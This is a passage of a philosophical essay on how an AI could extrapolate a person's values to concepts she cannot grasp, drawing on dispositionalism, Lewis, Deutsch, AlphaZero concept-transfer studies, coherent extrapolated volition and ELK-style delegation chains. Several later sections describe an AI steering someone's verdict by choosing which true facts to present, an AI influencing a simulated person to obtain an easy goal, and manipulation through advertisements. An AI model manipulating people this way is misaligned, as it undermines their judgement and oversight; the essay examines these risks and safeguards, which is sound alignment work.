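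Berg (2025) argues in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content* that the requirement of stability doesn't rule out every strange rule. Suppose Nadia attempts a sum repeatedly and always answers by adding. The sceptic suggests that she means a rule that agrees with addition except on prime-numbered attempts, when it follows quaddition. If so, she makes a mistake on each of those attempts. But primes make up 4 of the first 10 attempts, 25 of the first 100 and 168 of the first 1,000, and the proportion continues to fall towards zero. Her answers are therefore stable for the strange rule as well as for addition.

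Guardo's objection is more general. Nadia is disposed to give certain answers when sober and others when drunk, and she has both dispositions now. A defender of the theory has to explain why only the sober ones should determine what she means. It would be circular to reply that they give the right answers, because the theory was supposed to explain what makes an answer right.

In arithmetic this is mostly a problem for philosophers, since everyone agrees that 68 + 57 is 125, even if a drunk person would answer differently. With values it becomes a practical problem. Nadia may judge a company's treatment of its workers differently when she is calm than when she is angry. Anger can distort people's judgement, but it can also make them notice an injustice they had been ignoring. A designer who stores only her calm verdicts has made an ethical decision, and there are no agreed answers to check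 it against.

### The more natural extension

David Lewis accepted that a person's dispositions might fit both addition and quaddition. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that the person means addition anyway, because it is more natural. In Lewis's sense, a property is natural to the extent that the things that have it are really alike. Electric charge is perfectly natural. Adding is less so, but it treats all numbers in the same way, whereas quadding does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones, so Lewis says it is "worse by a disjunction". He also used naturalness to explain what laws of nature are, so he didn't invent it to answer Kripke.

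Boghossian doubts that one notion of naturalness can cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses another objection, that the theory seems to give speakers no part in deciding what they mean. This is more worrying for values than for arithmetic. People care about many things that are not natural in Lewis's sense, such as a particular football club, and it would be strange to correct them because another object of devotion was simpler.

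Naturalness would still narrow down the 256 extensions of Nadia's verdicts. For example, a rule that reverses all her verdicts whenever Q is present is unnatural in the same way as quadding. But at least three fairly simple rules remain. Nadia calls a situation good if it has at least two of her three features. Q might make no difference. It might count as a fourth good feature, so that a situation with Q would need only one of the others. Or it might count against a situation, which would then need all three. Each rule agrees with every verdict Nadia can give, and none seems less natural than the other two.

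Under all three rules, a situation with Q is good if the people in it are comfortable, willing and well informed, and bad if they are in agony, coerced and deceived. So naturalness does support Nadia's expectation about agony and deceit, at least when coercion is also present. The rules give different results for each of the six situations in between, because they differ on whether Q is good, bad or neither.

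### More of the same harm

Some value judgements, like addition, can be made by repeating a simple procedure. Suppose two disasters each break a huge number of legs, and Nadia wants to know which is worse. She could cross one name off each disaster's list of victims, and repeat this until one list runs out. With a trillion names she would never finish, but every step is easy. If she thinks a broken leg matters equally whoever it belongs to, she has a composite disposition to judge that the disaster with the longer list is worse. The view that present dispositions settle the answer is convincing here, even though she can't imagine a trillion broken legs.

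Another advantage of addition is that Nadia only has to carry a zero or a one from each column to the next, however long the numbers are. A reader of a novel has to remember a good deal of what happened in earlier chapters, and the amount grows with the length of the book. Someone who read each page perfectly but forgot the others couldn't judge the plot. The same may apply to a concept as large as a library. If it depends on how the books bear on one another, combining Nadia's judgements of single books doesn't produce a judgement of the whole.

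Even where a procedure exists, it may not reflect what the person values. People's concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of victims. This could be a mistake, like forgetting to carry in addition. But someone might believe, after careful thought, that the badness of a disaster approaches a limit as the number of victims rises. People seriously defend this position in ethics, although a rule that changes for large numbers would be absurd in arithmetic.

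Repeating a judgement can also lead to a conclusion that the person rejects. Nadia might agree that one person's torture is less bad than slightly milder torture for a thousand people, and that this is less bad than something slightly milder again for a million. If she agrees at every step, her judgements together imply that enough mild headaches are worse than one person's torture, which many people refuse to accept. A long sum doesn't create this conflict, because Nadia has no separate opinion about what the total should be. In the torture case she does have an opinion about the result, so she is disposed both to accept each step and to reject the conclusion. An AI would have to overrule either her verdict on the conclusion or her judgement about one of the steps.

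### Goods of a new kind

Repeating a procedure can't produce a verdict on a good unlike anything the person has judged before. Boghossian points out that even if we can separate the rule for adding from the numbers it applies to, it is unclear what the rule and the things it applies to would be for a concept like *ought*. The best argument about goods of a new kind comes from Bostrom, who uses a theory Lewis proposed about values, not meaning.

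On this theory, a person's values are exactly the things they would want to want if they were perfectly acquainted with those things and thought about them as clearly as possible. The definition uses "want to want" because people have some desires they would rather not have. A smoker may want a cigarette but wish they didn't, so smoking need not be one of their values. The theory also allows for values that people don't know they have. Someone who has never heard jazz might already value it in this sense, if they would want to want it once they knew it well.

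Bostrom applies this to posthumans, beings with vastly greater capacities than people have now. Humans have special faculties, such as a sense of humour and an appreciation of music, and he sees no reason to think these are the only ones possible. A posthuman might enjoy goods that depend on faculties we lack. Bostrom argues that our present dispositions may already make such goods values for us, even though we can't fully appreciate them. If so, exploring them doesn't require us to give up our own values for someone else's.

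He claims only that some posthuman goods may be like this, not that any particular one is. If the theory is right, there is a fact about whether Q is among Nadia's values, but an AI would still have to discover it.

Whether there is such a fact depends on what perfect acquaintance involves. For the person who has never heard jazz, it involves listening to some records. For a good that requires a new faculty, someone would have to add the faculty first, so Guardo's question about the radio applies here too. Does Nadia already have a disposition to want the good if she were acquainted with it, or would she acquire the disposition along with the faculty? Bostrom expects that people could gain many new capacities and remain the same people, but the same person can acquire new dispositions, so this doesn't answer the question.

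The answer may differ from one faculty to another. Bostrom mentions the possibility of seeing infrared light. If someone gave Nadia infrared vision and she loved the look of a warm stove in a dark room, it would be natural to say that she had always been disposed to love it. The new sense would be like a larger display on the calculator, giving her existing tastes more to respond to. Handfield and Bird's privileging problem still applies, since someone would have to show that her tastes are separate from her senses, but this separation seems plausible enough.

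Bostrom also thinks that people may miss some values because their capacity to deliberate is limited. The comparison with a display is much weaker here, because deliberating is part of how Nadia comes to want one thing and not another. Greatly improving her reasoning might be more like changing the processor than the display.

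## The view that the concept can be explained to the person

The problem with Q arises only if Nadia can't understand it, and an AI that understands Q might be able to teach it to her. She could then judge situations with Q herself, and nobody would need to work out what her present disposition implies or rebuild her mind to find out. Alfred changed his mind after learning one fact about Doggo. Nadia might need several years of lessons, but she too would be learning with the mind she already has.

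Nadia may not need to learn the whole concept. The AI could tell her what it amounts to in terms she already has. For example, someone who knows how likely a nuclear reactor is to leak, and what a leak would do to them, can decide sensibly whether to live near it without knowing any nuclear physics. The AI could also break the concept into parts and let her judge each one.

### Universal explainers and closed minds

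The physicist David Deutsch holds the most ambitious version of this view. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he calls people universal explainers, meaning that a person can come to understand anything that has an explanation. A simple computer with enough time and memory can run any program that a more advanced one can, and Deutsch thinks something similar holds for minds that create explanations. Another mind might be faster or hold more in memory at once, but people can make up for that with patience, paper and machines. He compares believing that humans could never understand some part of the world to believing in the supernatural.

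The philosopher Colin McGinn disagrees. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), he says that a mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to that property. Monkeys can't form the concept of an electron, and McGinn sees no reason why humans should be free of such limits. His main example is whatever property of the brain explains consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection, which doesn't show us the brain, and about the brain through our senses, which show us only things arranged in space. McGinn argues that neither introspection nor the senses, nor anything we build on them, can lead us to the property that connects consciousness and the brain, even though it is a natural property. Bostrom suggests, more tentatively, that many of the big questions of philosophy may remain open because people aren't smart enough to answer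 them.

Daniel Dennett replied to McGinn that monkeys aren't puzzled by electrons, because they can't understand the question. Humans do understand the question about consciousness, so the comparison fails. This seems fair about consciousness, but it doesn't help with Q, since Nadia can't ask questions about Q either.

Deutsch's argument also has a gap. Like a computer, a person can work through a program's steps on paper without understanding the program. The fact about computers therefore shows only that people could carry out the steps, not that they can understand everything.

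Deutsch's argument also relies heavily on tools and patience. Suppose a concept depends on how the books in a library of 1,000 volumes bear on one another. There are 499,500 pairs of books. If Nadia spent an hour on each pair and worked 2,000 hours a year, she would need about 250 years. An AI could simulate her for that long and give her a notebook, without enlarging her memory. She could then look up any pair in her notes, but it is doubtful that she would understand the library. A better arrangement of the notes might help, and Deutsch could say that the purpose of explanation is to find one.

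McGinn's view may matter less for values than for philosophy. Suppose an AI grasps the property that McGinn thinks humans can't grasp, examines Doggo, and tells Alfred that Doggo isn't conscious. Alfred can understand this conclusion and change his mind without understanding the theory behind it.

Translation gets harder if the theory changes the concept. Perhaps what people call consciousness is two properties that have always occurred together in animals, and Doggo has only one of them. Both "Doggo is conscious" and "Doggo isn't conscious" would then mislead Alfred. To choose between them, the AI would have to know which property he cares about, and he has never had a reason to distinguish them.

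### Would an AI's concepts be alien?

An AI would have much less to explain if it thought in concepts like ours, and it probably would according to the natural abstraction hypothesis, which the researcher John Wentworth has developed. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* describes it as the claim that basic features of the world lead almost all kinds of mind to the same concepts.

The behaviour of a gas illustrates why this view might be true. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but someone outside the container can predict almost everything they care about from a few numbers, such as temperature and pressure, because the details of individual molecules average out. Any mind that needs to predict what the gas will do has a good reason to discover temperature, whatever that mind is made of.

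*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that whether more capable systems will replace a human concept depends on the kind of concept. They probably won't replace the concept of a dog, because there may be no better way to pick out dogs than by the features people already use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more open to replacement. People have replaced their fundamental physics several times since ancient Greece while keeping their idea of a dog, and a very capable AI would probably replace the physics again. It would also invent concepts for particular purposes, as people invented the pawn when they invented chess. This is partly reassuring, since the concepts for much of what people care about are more like the concept of a dog than those of fundamental physics.

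AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It never saw a human game, and nothing in its training rewarded it for playing like a person. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that researchers could nevertheless detect many human chess concepts in its internal activity. This is better evidence for natural abstractions than similar findings about language models, which could have learned human concepts from human text.

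But a system can represent human concepts without using them to decide what to do. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They describe the deeper representations as alien. A more ordinary explanation is that the last layers only have to select a move, so they can discard information that doesn't help with that.

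Comparisons between AI systems are also mixed. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as vision and language models improve, they increasingly agree about which things are similar to which. The agreement they measured was still only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models had also all learned from data people produced, so it is unclear whether a system with less human data would agree with them.

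### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from AlphaZero that people did not have and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

AlphaZero chooses a move by looking ahead along many possible lines of play. The researchers took the line it preferred and compared it with lines it had considered and rejected. AlphaZero's network represents each position as a long list of numbers, *z*. The researchers looked for another list, *v*, that satisfied

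*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at each step, where *z*⁺ comes from the preferred line, *z*⁻ comes from a rejected one, and the dot means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In other words, *v* picks out something that the good line has at least as much of as the bad one. (They reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.) Many lists would satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. Each *v* was a candidate concept.

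They then checked whether they could teach each candidate to a weaker program, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions. They trained it on some positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers also dropped any concept that they could reconstruct as well from human games as from AlphaZero's, which eliminated 27.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 17 would survive both stages.

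The grandmasters first tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named the concepts or explained them in words.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles solved before | Puzzles solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Each grandmaster saw different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of these, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

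In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king's defences, then retreated it to the same square. Several moves later, that weakness made it worth giving up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which players normally regard as a bad trade. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two afterwards.

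This is encouraging, but the study was small. It compared the pupil programs with a group trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but it had no comparison group for the grandmasters, so some of their improvement may have come from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

The earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), concluded that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not ultimately beyond human grasp. That may be true of the concepts the grandmasters saw, but the researchers had already discarded every candidate that they couldn't teach to a weaker program. The discarded candidates made up 97.6% of the total, but many were probably familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the experiment can't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is unteachable. The researchers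 also searched only for concepts that a single list of numbers could capture.

Chess also has the advantage that everyone agrees the aim is to win, so a grandmaster can learn that a queen sacrifice is good by seeing that it works. An AI could teach Nadia to recognise Q from examples in the same way. But if it marked each example "good" or "bad", as AlphaZero's solutions do, it would be teaching her the judgement it was supposed to learn from her.

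The grandmasters learned without words, and Schut and colleagues suspect that a new concept may need a new word, since any description in existing words will make it sound like something familiar. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued for coining such words in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). In a follow-up the same year, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt and colleagues added a new word to a language model, trained only that word's meaning on examples, and asked the model to explain it in ordinary English. They tested the explanations by giving them to a model in place of the word and checking whether its behaviour changed in the same way. Some explanations passed this test even though their words seemed to people unrelated to the concept, so an explanation that works for a model can still fail to help a person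 understand.

### Checking a proof and understanding it

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. An AI can explain the hypothesis itself to a patient reader. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) is an interactive introduction that Dunn had Claude Fable 5.2 write. It begins with the sum 1/1*ˢ* + 1/2*ˢ* + 1/3*ˢ* and so on, which approaches about 1.645 when *s* is 2. Mathematicians extend this function of *s* to complex numbers. According to the hypothesis, the extended function equals zero only on one vertical line, apart from some well-understood exceptions, and this has consequences for how the prime numbers are spread out.

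The proof that Alpöge released, by contrast, is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files passed. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that independently written checking programs also accepted the proof. The Riemann hypothesis is true, and mathematicians can now rely on it.

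Few mathematicians could say why the Riemann hypothesis is true. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge published a short sketch of the argument, but an expert told Quanta Magazine (*Transformation*, 2026) that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. Alpöge also has a version in ordinary mathematical prose, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives its length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge had first said it was more than 250,000 pages, but later admitted that he was joking.

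Mathematicians understand some of the proof. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides it into one hard estimate and two well-understood steps. The estimate limits how large certain sums over prime numbers can get. The first step shows that a zero to the right of the line would break that limit, and the second uses a symmetry of the function to rule out zeros to the left. Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of several AI systems, derives the hypothesis from a main inequality, but that inequality rests on 13 statements the guide doesn't prove. People can therefore understand how the estimate leads to the theorem, but most of the difficulty remains in the estimate.

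These reports date from the proof's first ten days, so they aren't evidence that it is beyond human understanding. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. This supports Deutsch's view, since the first form of an idea can make it look much larger than it is. But the shortest form of an idea isn't always the easiest to understand. The version that Sernau's group posted for readers is about 300,000 lines long, around four times the length of the compact one.

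A verdict about Q would lack two advantages that the proof has, so Nadia may not be able to rely on it in the way people might rely on the proof without understanding it. First, mathematicians understand what the proof proves. Rubinstein shows the final theorems as they appear in Lean and explains why they express the Riemann hypothesis. Nadia couldn't understand the statement "situations with Q are good", because she doesn't understand Q. Second, the proof depends on only three axioms, all standard in Lean, whereas people have no comparable agreement about the starting points of ethics. A computer could check that a verdict follows from certain principles, but someone would still have to decide whether Nadia accepts the principles and whether they apply to Q.

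De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that mathematicians want a proof to give them reasons they can grasp and share, so that they don't have to take anyone's word for the result. They are right that understanding is a separate achievement, though "empty" is too harsh for a result that settles the question. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, asks contributors to state how much of their paper they understand. Likewise, if Nadia defers to a reliable machine about Q, she hasn't judged Q herself.

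The proof also shows a limit of breaking a concept into parts. Lean reduces an enormous argument to steps so small that a simple program can check them, and if every step is valid, so is the whole argument. But a person who accepts every part of something may not accept the whole. Nadia might see nothing wrong with a shop recording her purchases, a street camera filming her, or a phone company logging her calls, and still object strongly to someone combining these into a complete record of her life. An AI that showed her only the parts of Q would need to know how she would want to combine them.

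### What a translation leaves out

Bostrom suggests that our best theories may be shadows of the truth, "oversimplified and dumbed-down to fit inside a human brain". A translation of a concept Nadia can't understand would also be a shadow, because she could understand the translation only if it left something out.

Leaving things out is harmless if they don't matter to her. Suppose the AI is describing a situation that has 20 features, and she can consider only five at once. It could choose those five in 15,504 ways. To choose well, it has to know which features would affect her verdict. It can learn this from her other judgements for ordinary features, such as pain, but it doesn't know whether Q would affect her verdict.

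A translation can be accurate in every detail and still leave out what matters. For example, an AI could truthfully tell Alfred that Doggo runs to greet him, wags its tail and seems to enjoy the park, and Alfred would go on caring about Doggo's happiness.

Researchers could test a translation if some people can learn the full concept. They could teach it to those people and compare their verdicts with those of similar people who had read only the translation. If the two groups agreed, the translation probably kept what mattered. The test works for concepts that are hard to teach, but it can't be run when no human can learn the concept and a translation is indispensable, because nobody could be taught the concept for the comparison.

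Nadia could also ask the AI, "Have you left out anything that would change my mind?" An honest AI could often answer this, for example if it had skipped a side effect that she would understand at once. But if it left out the nature of Q itself, it can answer only by predicting how she would judge something she can't understand, and the translation was supposed to make that prediction unnecessary.

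### Steering with true statements

Whoever chooses the facts can influence the verdict without lying. Suppose there are ten facts about Q that Nadia can understand, all equally important to her, with five in its favour and five against. She can weigh three at once, and approves of Q if at least two of them are favourable. Of the 120 sets of three facts the AI could choose, 60 would lead her to approve of Q and 60 would not. An AI that can predict her reactions could get whichever verdict it wanted.

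Even without malice, an AI that rewards itself for short, satisfying explanations might drift towards facts that people find easy to accept. Choosing facts at random would remove this bias but leave Nadia's verdict to chance.

A better safeguard is to try many selections and see whether the verdict changes. If nine of the ten facts were favourable, Nadia would approve whichever three she heard. If eight were favourable, she would approve in 112 of the 120 cases, but an AI could still pick one of the other eight and make her disapprove. An AI could act only on verdicts that stay the same across nearly all selections, and treat the rest as unsettled. A second AI presenting the opposite case would also help, although it could make the evidence look more balanced than it is. With eight facts in favour and two against, Nadia would hear three for and two against.

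Both safeguards assume a fair way of counting facts. Suppose the eight favourable facts each describe an improvement in someone's health. The AI could truthfully list them separately or combine them into the single statement that people would be healthier, which would leave Nadia with one fact in favour and two against. Because health is familiar, she could notice that the single statement covers a lot and give it more weight. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* warns that a system whose concepts people can't follow would find it easier to mislead them, because they would have trouble checking its claims. If the facts were about Q itself, Nadia couldn't tell whether the AI had divided them up fairly, and the AI couldn't find out by asking her how much each one mattered.

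## The view that the modelled person should be made smarter

If Nadia can't understand Q even after years of lessons, an AI could still model a Nadia who can, by giving her a larger memory, faster reasoning or a new faculty. It could then ask the modelled Nadia about Q. On this view, the modelled Nadia's verdict belongs to the present Nadia in the same way that the wish for box B belongs to Fred, who asked for box A only because he didn't know the diamond was in box B.

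But someone has to choose the enhancements and explain why the resulting judgement is still Nadia's. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition leaves much of that choice to the person.

### What coherent extrapolated volition allows

Yudkowsky proposed, in language he called poetic, that an AI work out what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act where these wishes agree strongly enough, which is what "coherent" means in the proposal's name. He intended this procedure as a starting point, which people's extrapolated wishes could replace entirely.

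Enhancement comes mainly from the clause "thought faster", which also covers thinking smarter. He has in mind "straightforward transforms of existing cognitive processes". Letting Nadia hold fifty things in mind instead of five, or reason a thousand times faster, fits this description. Giving her a faculty for representing Q doesn't obviously fit, because she has no existing process to enlarge. Extra neurons might develop into such a faculty, but they could develop in many ways, and the instruction to make her smarter doesn't determine which.

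Another clause concerns character. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. Fred actually hates Steve and made up the danger, but he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing. An AI that can inspect Fred's mind predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. He suspects that if people routinely modified themselves, we would think of Fred's later regret much as we think of his regret on opening an empty box.

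If that is right, enhancing a person may seem different from informing them partly because nobody can enhance people much yet. But Fred already holds the belief that condemns the murder, and calming his hatred only lets that belief prevail. Nadia has no belief about Q for an enhancement to bring out.

The clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people some control over the extrapolation. Before the AI works out Fred's volition, it checks whether Fred would want a particular desire to count towards it. Yudkowsky states this rule for desires and aspects of personality, but it extends naturally to mental capacities. For example, Nadia might welcome a better memory but refuse a change that made her indifferent to strangers.

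Arbital applies a similar rule to changes of mind. If a pill made someone approve of murder, murder would still be wrong, and the pill would only have stopped the person from caring. Even a rotating pattern of pixels that hijacks her brain might change Nadia's mind, so the extrapolation should follow only the changes that she would endorse as responses to valid arguments. Defenders of enhancement can then reasonably say that the enhanced Nadia's verdict speaks for the present Nadia, because the changes were selected according to her present standards.

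Arbital uses the example of someone estimating the number of grains of sand on a beach to show how greater capacity can serve a question the person already has. With enough knowledge and speed, the same brain would correctly answer the question it can now answer only badly. This is convincing for sand because the person already knows how to count, but it is less convincing for Q because Nadia has neither a procedure nor a question.

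### When a person's wishes can't choose the changes

Some people, if given control over how an AI extrapolates their views, would stop it from doing so. A commenter on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* worries that people's moral views depend heavily on their surroundings and on competition for status, which may lead many of them to want their views frozen against further reflection. An AI that followed their wishes would leave their views unchanged. Checking whether they would still want this if they understood their own motives better would already begin the reflection they refused.

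A person may also have no relevant wishes. Yudkowsky points out that a six-month-old baby doesn't want to become an adult. The expectation that it will grow up is in its genes and its parents, not in its own mind. If an AI extrapolated only what it found in that mind, it might produce an enormously capable baby. He uses the case to argue against starting from each individual's volition separately, but it is also a problem for letting people choose their own enhancements.

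Nadia is much better placed than the baby because she can say that she wants to think clearly, remember accurately and stay kind. But several different faculties might let her represent Q while meeting all those conditions, and she can't prefer one to another because she doesn't know what any of them would be like. Her wishes would rule out many bad enhancements but would still leave part of the choice to whoever builds the AI.

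### Fred's distance from himself

Yudkowsky imagines asking a hunter-gatherer version of Fred what an AI's code should look like. Besides learning to program, Fred would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask and think about the possible futures of the human species. He would also come to reject many beliefs that everyone around him holds. Yudkowsky asks whether Fred as he is now would recognise any of the people he might become, and expects that different possible Freds would write different AIs.

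He uses the word *distance* for how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. It also reflects how firm the steps of the extrapolation were. He calls the measure ad hoc and gives it these grades:

- *Ground zero* is the person's actual decision, such as Fred's request for box A.
- *Short distance* covers wishes the person would readily agree with after an explanation. Fred's wish for box B is one.
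- *Medium distance* covers wishes that would become obvious to the person, but only after a long education and much argument. Yudkowsky puts sparing Steve here.
- *Long distance* covers wishes that the present person finds "not outrageous or annoying, but blankly incomprehensible".

In principle, a teacher could take someone a medium distance without making them smarter. A wish that depends on a concept the person cannot understand is at long distance by definition, because no explanation would let the present person follow it. Yudkowsky's formula permits the kind of extrapolation that Q requires, but he trusts long-distance results least. He would give more weight to a distant self's warnings than to its positive requests.

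Between friends, Yudkowsky would allow only short distances. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter, because people predict one another badly and are too willing to interfere for someone else's good. He thinks an AI needs different precautions. Better prediction would deal with part of the worry, but Nadia still couldn't object to a verdict about Q as Fred can object to a friend's argument, because she couldn't follow the argument for it.

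Yudkowsky doesn't rule out long distances. He can imagine handing the world over to an incomprehensible volition, but "would want there to be a comprehensible reason". He would have people's medium-distance volitions decide whether to go that far. In Nadia's case, a well-educated Nadia, whose views the present Nadia could eventually understand, would decide whether to rely on a much stranger version of herself.

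### Adding capacities and removing them

Even if Nadia chooses every change, the changes might turn her into a different person. Bostrom argues that adding capacities threatens a person's identity less than removing them. If brain damage destroyed most of Nadia's memory, her friends might wonder whether she was still the same person, but they would not wonder this if she woke up with twice the memory and everything else intact.

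However, additions and removals are hard to separate. Bostrom himself mentions that nobody could both break any habit easily and form habits that are hard to break, so gaining one ability means losing the other. If Nadia could never forget an insult, she might become less forgiving, even though the designer had only improved her memory. A designer who counts only what the enhancement adds could miss a change that greatly affects Nadia's verdicts.

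Bostrom also accepts that some ways of existing may be so different from ours that no present person could survive the change to them. He compares this with the old puzzle of whether a soul that loses most of its earthly attributes before God admits it to heaven is still the same person. His argument therefore supports moderate enhancement much more than the creation of a mind that grasps what no human can. Even if Nadia survived such a change, she might have acquired new dispositions, so her survival wouldn't show that she was already disposed to reach the later verdict.

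He doesn't think survival is all that matters. People might be content for some parts of themselves to flourish while others disappeared. But they may not know which parts they would give up until they understand the alternatives better, so he recommends exploring the alternatives carefully and in small steps.

### Letting each stage choose the next

The stepwise version of the view turns this advice into a procedure. Nadia approves a slightly improved Nadia, who approves another slightly improved one, and so on until one of them can judge Q, so none of them has to approve a mind vastly unlike her own.

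There is a good reason to prefer small steps to a single leap. Yudkowsky imagines an American from 1800 looking at America in 2000. An abolitionist might be delighted that slavery had gone, but most abolitionists would have been disgusted by interracial marriage. If the country had needed the approval of someone from 1800 for the whole outcome, it might have missed changes we now think were plainly right. A series of people, each knowing a little more than the last, might have accepted them.

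In 2012, Christiano defined a goal for an AI that relied on one long process of reflection. He believed it was the first precise goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. A human is simulated in detail in a hypothetical environment with very powerful resources. The simulated person thinks for as long as necessary and then specifies what is valuable, and the AI adopts the answer as its goal. The person could presumably use the resources to become smarter, but the definition doesn't require anyone else to approve each change.

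A commenter on *Formalizing value extrapolation*, a post about the idea, objected that the AI might influence what the hypothetical person writes in order to give itself a goal that is easy to achieve. The AI could do this without any contact between them. For example, if the person tries to predict what the AI will do, the AI could choose its behaviour with that prediction in mind.

The 2012 definition had other difficulties. It is precise enough to run as a program in principle, but running it would take so long that even a powerful AI might be unable to reason about the result. A person changed by so much thinking might also reach bad conclusions.

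Christiano's research group, the Alignment Research Center, described a stepwise alternative in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021). Most of that work concerns how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows. An appendix supposes that researchers have managed this for questions humans can understand, and considers how it could help with questions they can't. One example is whether an alien form of life matters morally, since the answer may depend on concepts that nobody has yet. In simplified form, with Nadia as the first person, the procedure works like this:

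1. The AI considers many ways the next day could go. Each contains a slightly later Nadia, and the AI answers the present Nadia's questions about what happened to her.
2. Nadia chooses whichever later self she would most like to make decisions on her behalf. She might reject one who had missed a meal, for instance. She may also choose another person or a machine.
3. The AI predicts whom that delegate would choose in turn, and repeats this many times.
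4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the final delegate would like most.

Nobody in the chain has to judge something they can't understand. The first Nadia considers only the next 24 hours, while a much later delegate may have learned enough to have a view about alien life or Q. The AI doesn't need to predict that view in detail either. It can mostly keep people safe, gather resources for them, and wait for them to work out what they want. The procedure is therefore attractive when a decision can be postponed, but less helpful if the AI has to choose tomorrow between outcomes with and without Q.

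Small steps also help more with some concepts than with others. If a concept is hard because it has many parts, each delegate might grasp a few more of the connections between them, and the previous delegate could check most of the new one's work. But if understanding Q requires a faculty that is either present or absent, some delegate must be the first to have it, chosen by someone who lacks it. That person faces the same problem as the present Nadia does in deciding whom to trust about Q. The chain avoids this problem only if the faculty can develop gradually, and nobody knows whether it can.

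A delegate might also have a reason to keep quiet. If a wise later Nadia realises that something went wrong in the process that led to her and reports it, the AI may choose a different future in which she never exists. Critics have also asked whether an AI could predict the choices of delegates who live in very unlikely worlds, since even an AI that was good at gaining power would have had little need to understand such worlds.

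### Manipulation and strange air

Approval at every step doesn't rule out manipulation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a hypothetical brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible and picks a ten-second advertisement for someone to watch. Five years later the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful, without anything having looked wrong to them along the way.

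As a safeguard, the Center suggests comparing this viewer with all the people they might have become after watching other advertisements. The viewer had no strong preference between the advertisements beforehand. If nearly all of those other future selves think a world full of paperclips would be bad, the AI should discount the one who disagrees. This works even if nobody understands how the manipulation happened.

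But an unusual result isn't always a mistake. Suppose people could breathe many mixtures of gas without immediate harm, but every mixture except ordinary air slowly drove them mad. Most of their possible future selves would then be mad, so the comparison would favour the mad ones. The Center therefore adds that the AI should give extra weight to conditions like those in which humans evolved.

That addition is sensible, but it counts against enhancement. A mind with ten times the usual memory is much further from anything in human history than a person breathing slightly unusual air. Increasing the memory gradually gives people a chance to notice problems and stop, but the resulting mind is just as far from anything in human history.

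### How much survives a hundred steps

Errors can also accumulate without a manipulator. Suppose the present Nadia has given verdicts on 1,000 ordinary situations and an AI takes the modelled Nadia through 100 enhancements. Each one leaves unchanged 99% of the original verdicts that still remain, and no changed verdict ever changes back. About 990 survive the first step and 904 survive the first ten. After 100 steps the surviving share is

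0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so only about 366 of the original 1,000 verdicts are left. Every stage approved a successor who had kept 99% of the original verdicts still in place, yet the last stage disagrees with the first about nearly two thirds of them. Nobody asked the first Nadia whether she approved of the last.

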